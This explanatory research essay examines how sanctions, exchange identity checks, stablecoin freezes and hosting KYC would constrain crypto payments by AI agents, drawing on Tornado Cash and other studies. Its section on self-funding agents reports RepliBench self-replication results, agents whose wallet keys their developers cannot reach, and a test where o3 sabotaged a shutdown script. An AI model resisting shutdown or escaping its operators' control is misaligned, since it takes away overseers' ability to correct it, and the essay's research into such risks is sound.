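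Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, studied Ethereum transactions involving the mixer Tornado Cash from January 2020 to December 2023. The sanctions on the mixer appear to have come as a surprise, since the price of its token peaked the day before they were announced. Average weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 afterwards, and withdrawals fell from 1,093 to 341. The number of new addresses also dropped and stayed low.

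But the mixer kept working. After a wave of withdrawals, every pool except the one for the largest deposits grew to hold more money than before the sanctions. The size of the pools matters because a mixer hides each user among the others' deposits.

Brownworth and colleagues also looked at whether builders would exclude Tornado Cash transactions. Builders are specialist firms that choose which transactions go into each block of the Ethereum ledger, and 12 of them assembled about 79% of blocks. The share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the sanctions. When a court sided with OFAC in August 2023, some large builders began leaving the transactions out, and two builders then accounted for more than half of the blocks that included them. A few firms that are neither banks nor exchanges could therefore obstruct a self-keyed agent's payments. However, they seem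 to do so only when the law is clear, and a payment can still go through if one builder is willing to include it.

In *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025), Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone extended the analysis to two more blockchains and to June 2025. They report that activity fell by more than 90% within a month on all three, including the two with weaker ties to the United States. They find that Ethereum pool balances kept shrinking, which contradicts the New York study.

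A later count favours the New York study. *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, by the blockchain data seller Bitquery, shows Ethereum balances falling from about 214,000 ether in mid-2022 to 88,000 that September, then recovering to 126,000 by mid-2023. Cristodaro and colleagues also report an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions, while Bitquery's busiest quarter before then works out at about 1,730 a week. The Cristodaro estimate of the fall in deposits still looks roughly right, because quarterly deposits in Bitquery's data dropped by 87% between the spring and the end of 2022.

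None of this shows where the missing users went. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the true displacement "remains unknown", since they couldn't see private swaps and had no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison. Crypto prices also fell sharply in 2022, which would have reduced activity anyway.

*Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) provides the best evidence on displacement because it also counts transactions on rival services. Daily transactions on the main version of Tornado Cash fell by 97%, but across all Ethereum privacy services they fell by only 48%. Some of the remaining activity moved to a rival called Railgun, whose share of transactions grew from 13% in 2022 to 71% in 2025, though of a smaller total. The 48% figure probably overstates the constraint, because it covers only Ethereum's main network, and by 2025 nearly half of mixing took place on cheaper networks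 connected to it.

Many users moved to Railgun, a service with more screening. Since May 2023, it has compared deposits with lists of addresses linked to hacks, scams and sanctions, and users can later prove that their money passed this check. The check excludes some criminal money, but it isn't due diligence because Railgun doesn't ask for names.

The users who stayed with Tornado Cash were harder to trace. The share of depositors who had received their money from an exchange that could be expected to know who they were fell from about 14% before the sanctions to under 3% afterwards. Wu and Bear also cite a study that found attackers used Tornado Cash in 78% of Ethereum security incidents up to mid-2025. They conclude that legitimate users left while criminals adapted.

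### After the sanctions ended

Cristodaro and colleagues saw no recovery by June 2025. Bitquery's data run to August 2026 and show deposits rising by 69% in April 2025, the first full month after OFAC lifted the sanctions. From such a low base, the early months of a rebound might be hard to see on a long chart. Whether Tornado Cash has now recovered depends on the measure:

| Measure | Compared with the peak before the sanctions |
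|---|---|
| Deposits per year | 6% higher |
| Ether held in the pools, August 2026 | 27% higher |
| Ether passing through | 38% lower |
| Wallets making deposits | 33% lower |
| Share of all Ethereum transactions | 33% lower |

In July 2026, the record month, nearly two-thirds of Tornado Cash deposits were of the smallest size and carried only 0.6% of the ether. A hundred wallets now supply 42% of the money, up from 24% before the sanctions. The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026) attributes $44 million of the roughly $57 million deposited on 23 July to one thief. Bitquery thinks scripts were already making some of the largest deposits.

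The Tornado Cash results probably overstate how far similar pressure would reduce payments by AI agents. When people leave a mixer, it becomes less useful to the remaining users, who have fewer others to hide among. A payment for web data works just as well if the seller has no other customers. But the person an agent acts for may still fear prosecution, and fear seems to have driven most ordinary users away from Tornado Cash.

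### When exchanges check identity

Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, tested whether unusually many crypto trades fell just under FATF's optional threshold of 1,000 dollars or euros for identity checks. The data covered 150 million trades between crypto and ordinary money from 66 exchanges in 12 countries over two months in 2020.

Most exchanges that used the threshold had two to three times as many trades just below it as expected from the rest of the pattern. For trades of bitcoin for yen, there were eight times as many. The excess didn't appear at exchanges that checked everyone or at unregulated ones. When the British Virgin Islands introduced the threshold in July 2020, the share of nearby bitcoin trades that fell within $10 below it rose by 7.6 percentage points more than at unregulated exchanges. Nershi calls this result suggestive because there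 was little data from before the change and the exchanges may not have introduced the checks at once.

Verifying their identity was free for customers and took a single application, so those who kept their trades small presumably cared a good deal about not giving a name. They could avoid the check by making smaller trades at the same exchange, which is the easiest kind of displacement and one that software does very well. An exchange that checks everyone removes this option. The study can't show how many customers such exchanges lost, and the argument that the rules push customers elsewhere depends on that number.

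People are slow to abandon exchanges altogether. *From CeFi to DeFi* (Ding, Ding and Lin, 2025) examines what users did after the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and lost its customers' money. Users mostly moved to other exchanges that looked safer, even though the collapse had shown the risk of not holding their own keys. The paper attributes this to a limited understanding of decentralised finance.

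An AI agent doesn't have that difficulty, since it can read a program's documentation and start using the program at once. Evidence about people therefore probably understates how easily agents would move.

People who want privacy badly enough do move elsewhere. Monero is a cryptocurrency whose ledger hides who paid whom, and many exchanges have dropped it. *Moneros Decentralized P2P Exchanges* (2025) reports that regulatory pressure and the loss of exchanges pushed Monero users towards decentralised exchanges and direct trading. LocalBitcoins and LocalMonero, two direct-trading sites run by companies, closed in 2023 and 2024. Platforms with less central control have since emerged, so at each step regulators have had less of a company to address.

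### Offshore exchanges

Activity can also move to a firm that has due diligence duties but doesn't carry them out. An offshore VASP serves customers outside the country where it is incorporated or located. FATF says some seek customers in places where they have no licence, ask for less identification and charge lower prices because they spend less on compliance. A company that didn't want an exchange asking about its AI agent could open an account with one of these firms.

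A company that used an offshore firm for its agent would take on more risk, and the firm would still need access to bank money. FATF reports that some offshore firms get it by opening accounts at licensed exchanges while posing as ordinary customers. Nershi writes that exchanges in unregulated places usually can't trade crypto for major currencies on a large scale because they lack reliable banks. A licensed exchange can therefore constrain offshore firms by examining its own customers, much as Binance could have examined its brokers.

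Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds* reports that after OFAC sanctions, inflows to the mixer Tornado Cash fell by 68% in 30 days, while average monthly inflows to Garantex, a Russian exchange sanctioned in April 2022, more than doubled. The most likely reason for the difference is that Garantex's customers had less to fear from American prosecutors.

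Garantex kept operating until March 2025, when Tether froze about $28 million of its coins and police in several countries seized its servers and web domains. The US Treasury later said that the exchange's staff had moved customers to a successor called Grinex. Business can thus move elsewhere quickly after enforcement when a service has loyal customers and a government that tolerates it.

More than a third of jurisdictions that license crypto businesses now require at least some offshore firms to hold a licence. If a firm operates without one, authorities can issue public warnings, have its app removed from app stores, cut off its access to local banks or prosecute it. According to FATF, countries that ban crypto businesses outright have made no progress in punishing those that operate anyway.

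### Converting coins to bank money

Investigators usually hope to identify the owner of an unhosted wallet when someone sells its coins for bank money, because the blockchain may link a sale at a licensed exchange to the agent's earlier payments.

But informal brokers will buy stablecoins for cash or bank transfers without a licence, and FATF finds them at the end of many laundering schemes. These brokers charge fees, so using them still costs money. Checks made when stablecoins are converted to ordinary money also miss any stablecoins that an agent earns and spends on its own upkeep.

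### Freezing stablecoins

A stablecoin issuer can freeze coins in an unhosted wallet without knowing who owns them. Most large issuers keep a list of blocked addresses in the coin's smart contract. To freeze a wallet, the issuer adds the wallet's address to the list, and the contract then rejects any transfer from that address. Some issuers can also destroy the frozen coins and issue replacements to a victim or a court.

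*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) notes that Circle reserves the right to freeze blocked addresses in its terms for USDC, the coin used in most x402 payments. The GENIUS Act also requires issuers to be able to carry out lawful freezing orders, even though regulators' proposed identification duty wouldn't cover most coin holders.

*StableAML* (2026) cites research showing that issuers had frozen more than $4 billion in USDT and $1 billion in USDC. Tether's largest freeze, in January 2026, blocked $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company. FATF quotes a Chainalysis estimate that illicit crypto transactions came to $154 billion in 2025, 84% of them in stablecoins. The $5 billion frozen over several years is only about 4% of that one year's stablecoin total. The comparison is rough, because a transaction total can count the same coin several times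 as it moves.

Freezing works best on large balances that stay in one place. A self-keyed agent that receives $20 each morning and spends it by evening has almost nothing to freeze, and its operator can make a new wallet in a second. An ownerless agent that kept its savings in USDC would be much more vulnerable. There would be no owner to identify through due diligence, but Circle could freeze the USDC and leave the agent unable to pay for its server. Someone would first have to connect the wallet to wrongdoing, and issuers usually freeze funds in response to a police request or a sanctions listing.

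Freezes can also affect the wrong people. In 2025 a Texas company, Riverstone Consultancy, sued Tether over a freeze of about $44.7 million, which it said Tether carried out for Bulgarian police without the proper legal process. No issuer appears to publish how many freezes it later reversed as mistakes, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate. AI agents could make mistakes more harmful. If a platform kept 500 customers' money at one address and one customer's agent handled stolen coins, freezing that address would stop all 500 customers' agents. An honest seller of data could also lose access to its income because one of its thousands of automated buyers paid with stolen coins.

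FATF describes a planned Swiss franc stablecoin with an allow-list, which would let only addresses with verified owners hold the coin. An agent could still hold its own keys, but somebody would know whose agent it was. FATF, which sets the rules, concedes that an allow-list may push people who want privacy out of the stablecoin system.

### Coins built to resist freezing

Some of that displacement has already happened. Huione, a financial group based in Cambodia, laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, according to FATF. After an issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, Huione launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised that nobody could freeze it. FATF attributes the launch directly to the freeze. In its March report, FATF also suggested that freezes of Iranian-linked wallets in mid-2025 might encourage their owners to switch to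 DAI, a dollar stablecoin with no freeze function that programs issue against deposits of other crypto, but it gave no figures to show that they had.

Switching coins has drawbacks for users. Coins backed by ordinary currency made up 95% of the stablecoin market by value in October 2025, and crypto-backed coins about 3% of stablecoin activity. An agent that refused to hold USDC would find few x402 sellers that accept anything else. Huione's coin also depended on Huione, which US authorities moved to cut off from the American financial system in October 2025. A coin that nobody can freeze is most useful to people who can persuade their suppliers to accept it, such as members of an established criminal network. A lone agent buying web data has little bargaining power, so the third premise is weaker on this point than it appears. That could change if sellers began accepting several coins and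 software swapped them automatically.

### Agents that pay for themselves

Displacement would be hardest to reverse if it produced ownerless agents. Researchers have studied the components of such an agent separately.

Customer checks constrained AI agents in *RepliBench*, a benchmark which the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025. Its 86 tasks measure whether an agent could survive and copy itself without help, and cover obtaining money and computing, copying a model's files, installing the copy on new machines and keeping it running. The five models tested could do many of the tasks but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up lasting copies. The institute judged that none of them posed a credible threat.

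Relying on that result now would be unwise. The institute later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and the models of late 2026 are considerably more capable.

Other research concerns whether anyone could stop such an agent. Hu, Liu and Rong, in *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), interviewed people who build and study agents that hold their wallet keys inside sealed processors, so that not even the developer can take the money. The builders value this design because users needn't trust a company, but it also prevents the developer from correcting the mistakes that language models still make. In separate tests in 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown, though whoever ran the machine could still have cut the power.

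Money may be the tighter limit at present. If an agent needed $50 a month for a server and a model, the $5,000 to $11,000 a month that Hodge attributes to AI agents on x402 would support only 100 to 220 of them, even if none of it went to human sellers. Agents could also trade or receive donations, but both are unreliable sources of income, so self-funding agents are a poor explanation for any displacement today. A self-keyed agent whose operator tops up the wallet and stays hidden is more realistic.

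### Identity checks on computing

If payment firms can't identify that operator, the duty could fall on the firms that supply what the agent runs on. Each possible place for a check has a different limit:

| Firm | What it could learn | What it could stop | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange or bank | Who bought or sold the coins | Conversion to bank money | Agents that earn and spend only crypto |
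| Stablecoin issuer | Addresses and amounts, but usually no names | Any transfer of its own coin | Coins without a freeze function |
| Hosting company | Who pays for the server | The agent itself | Foreign hosts and privately owned machines |
| Model provider | Who pays for the model | Access to that model | Models that anyone can download |

Governments have considered checks on hosting for other reasons. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and collect their names, addresses and payment details, mainly to stop hackers and foreign rivals from renting servers anonymously. The department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes checks on customers who rent enough computing power to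 train the most advanced models. That threshold would miss payment agents, because an agent that calls someone else's model can run on one of the cheapest servers.

Some model providers already check identity voluntarily. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued document before using some of its advanced models through its programming interface. The operator of a self-keyed agent can avoid such checks by running a downloadable model. FATF warns that criminals may use such models on their own hardware to get around commercial providers' safeguards. The best downloadable models are months behind the leading commercial ones, but an agent doesn't need the best model to buy web data. Checks by model providers would therefore constrain payment agents very little.

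Checks by hosting companies look more promising, because an agent needs a machine for as long as it runs and one check covers everything it does on that machine. If verifying a customer costs $2 and a small server costs $5 a month, the check would take about 3% of the host's first-year revenue from that customer, whether the agent made ten payments or 200,000. The cost of travel-rule messages, by contrast, rises with every payment.

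The hosting company would learn the customer's name but wouldn't see why the agent paid a particular address, and it has no experience judging whether a payment is suspicious. Investigators would still have to connect the wallet to the server. A duty to identify every customer would also cover millions of people who rent servers for blogs, games and private projects, including dissidents with good reasons to stay anonymous. A narrower duty could apply only to customers who run agents with wallets, but to find them the company would have to inspect customers' machines or rely on what customers tell it.

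Operators could avoid host checks by moving their agents to a foreign host or a home computer. Neither is difficult for someone with technical skill, and no study appears to have measured how many operators would move. A government that tried host checks could find out by recording how many small servers customers rented before and after, and whether the wallets it had already linked to those servers kept making payments.
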